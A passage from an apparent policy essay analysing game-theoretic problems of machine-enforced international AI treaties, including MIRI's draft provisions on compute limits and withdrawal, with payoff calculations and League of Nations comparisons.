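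Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, criticised researchers who had concluded from high rates of compliance that treaties need little enforcement. They accepted that compliance was generally good, but argued that this was often because states had written treaties that were easy to keep. Compliance with easy rules is weak evidence of how states would treat demanding ones.

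If nobody violates a machine-enforced treaty, the treaty might have deterred every violation, or it might forbid only what nobody wanted to do. For example, if governments capped training runs well above anything companies had planned, the chips would enforce the cap perfectly, but no company would have to change its plans.

A rough calculation shows why some states would want weaker enforcement. Suppose the treaty's protection is worth 6 to a member if punishment is certain and 3 if the others punish only a quarter of the time, and the penalty is 40. One state thinks it has a 5% chance of some day breaking the rules, and another puts its own chance at 20%. Certain punishment gives each state 3 more in protection, but it raises the expected penalty by 1.5 for the first state and 6 for the second, so only the second would prefer weaker enforcement.

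| | Certain punishment | Punishment a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| State with a 5% chance | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| State with a 20% chance | 6 − 8 = −2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The first state prefers the strict treaty. The second would join the loose one but would either stay out of the strict one or bargain for rules it was less likely to break. So guaranteed punishment attracts states that need little restraint and drives away some of those that need it most. The League's members did something similar after joining, when they loosened Article 16 in 1921.

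The calculation leaves out what the second state would lose by staying outside. MIRI proposes to give members access to shared computing, and to deny outsiders chips and bar their AI services from members' markets. If the second state would lose more than 2 by being excluded, it would join the strict treaty. But someone has to impose those penalties, and members that trade with outsiders would be tempted not to. If a state refused to join, the others might at least know which country to watch. That is weak evidence, though, because a government might also stay out from fear of false alarms or distrust of whoever had built the machines.

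A government also has more reason to hold out for better terms if a treaty may bind its country for good, so the talks may take longer. MIRI's draft lets a technical body tighten limits on computing immediately in an emergency, and the change stands for 30 days unless the council objects. This would help the rules keep up with the technology, but a state that had bargained for a generous limit could lose it soon after joining.

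A right to withdraw would make joining less frightening, but a state that could leave overnight would have another way to drop its share of a penalty whenever it liked. In MIRI's draft, a departing state has to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large groups of chips, and members could still act against it afterwards if it raced towards superintelligence. The twelve-month requirement would work only if the state co-operated throughout or the other members forced it to.

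### Building it and leaving it on

Enforcement by machine can end free-riding on a penalty under fairly narrow conditions. The penalty has to start by itself, and the members together must gain at least as much from it as they lose. Each state must also be unable to stop its own share, or lose more by stopping it than it would save. Deposits and chip licences could meet these conditions for some AI agreements. A trade ban could meet them only if governments gave up real control over their customs and banks. Military force is furthest from meeting them, because a state would have to let a machine send its troops to war and be unable to call them back.

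Even where the conditions hold, states first have to build the system, and they can free-ride on that too. Suppose it costs 20 to build and is worth 7 to each of the ten states. A state would lose 13 if it built the system alone, but gain 7 if others built it without its help.

This stage has one advantage over punishing an aggressor, because the states can make their payments conditional. The treaty could take effect, and the money fall due, only once all ten had ratified. Each state would then pay 2 for a gain of 7 if it ratified, and get nothing if it refused. This is Tennenholtz's rule written as a ratification clause, and governments could use it without AI. But a state might refuse to pay and wait for the others to change the clause. If the other nine went ahead without it, each would pay about 2.2 and still come out nearly 4.8 ahead, while the state that refused would gain the full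 7 without paying.

No clause of this kind can keep the system running afterwards. The members would have to maintain it through years when nothing happened, then leave it running when it began to hurt them. A small state might do this because it couldn't disable the system or would lose too much by trying. The United States and China could probably bypass almost any machine they had helped to design, so leaving it on would remain a choice for them, much as joining sanctions was for the League's members in 1935.
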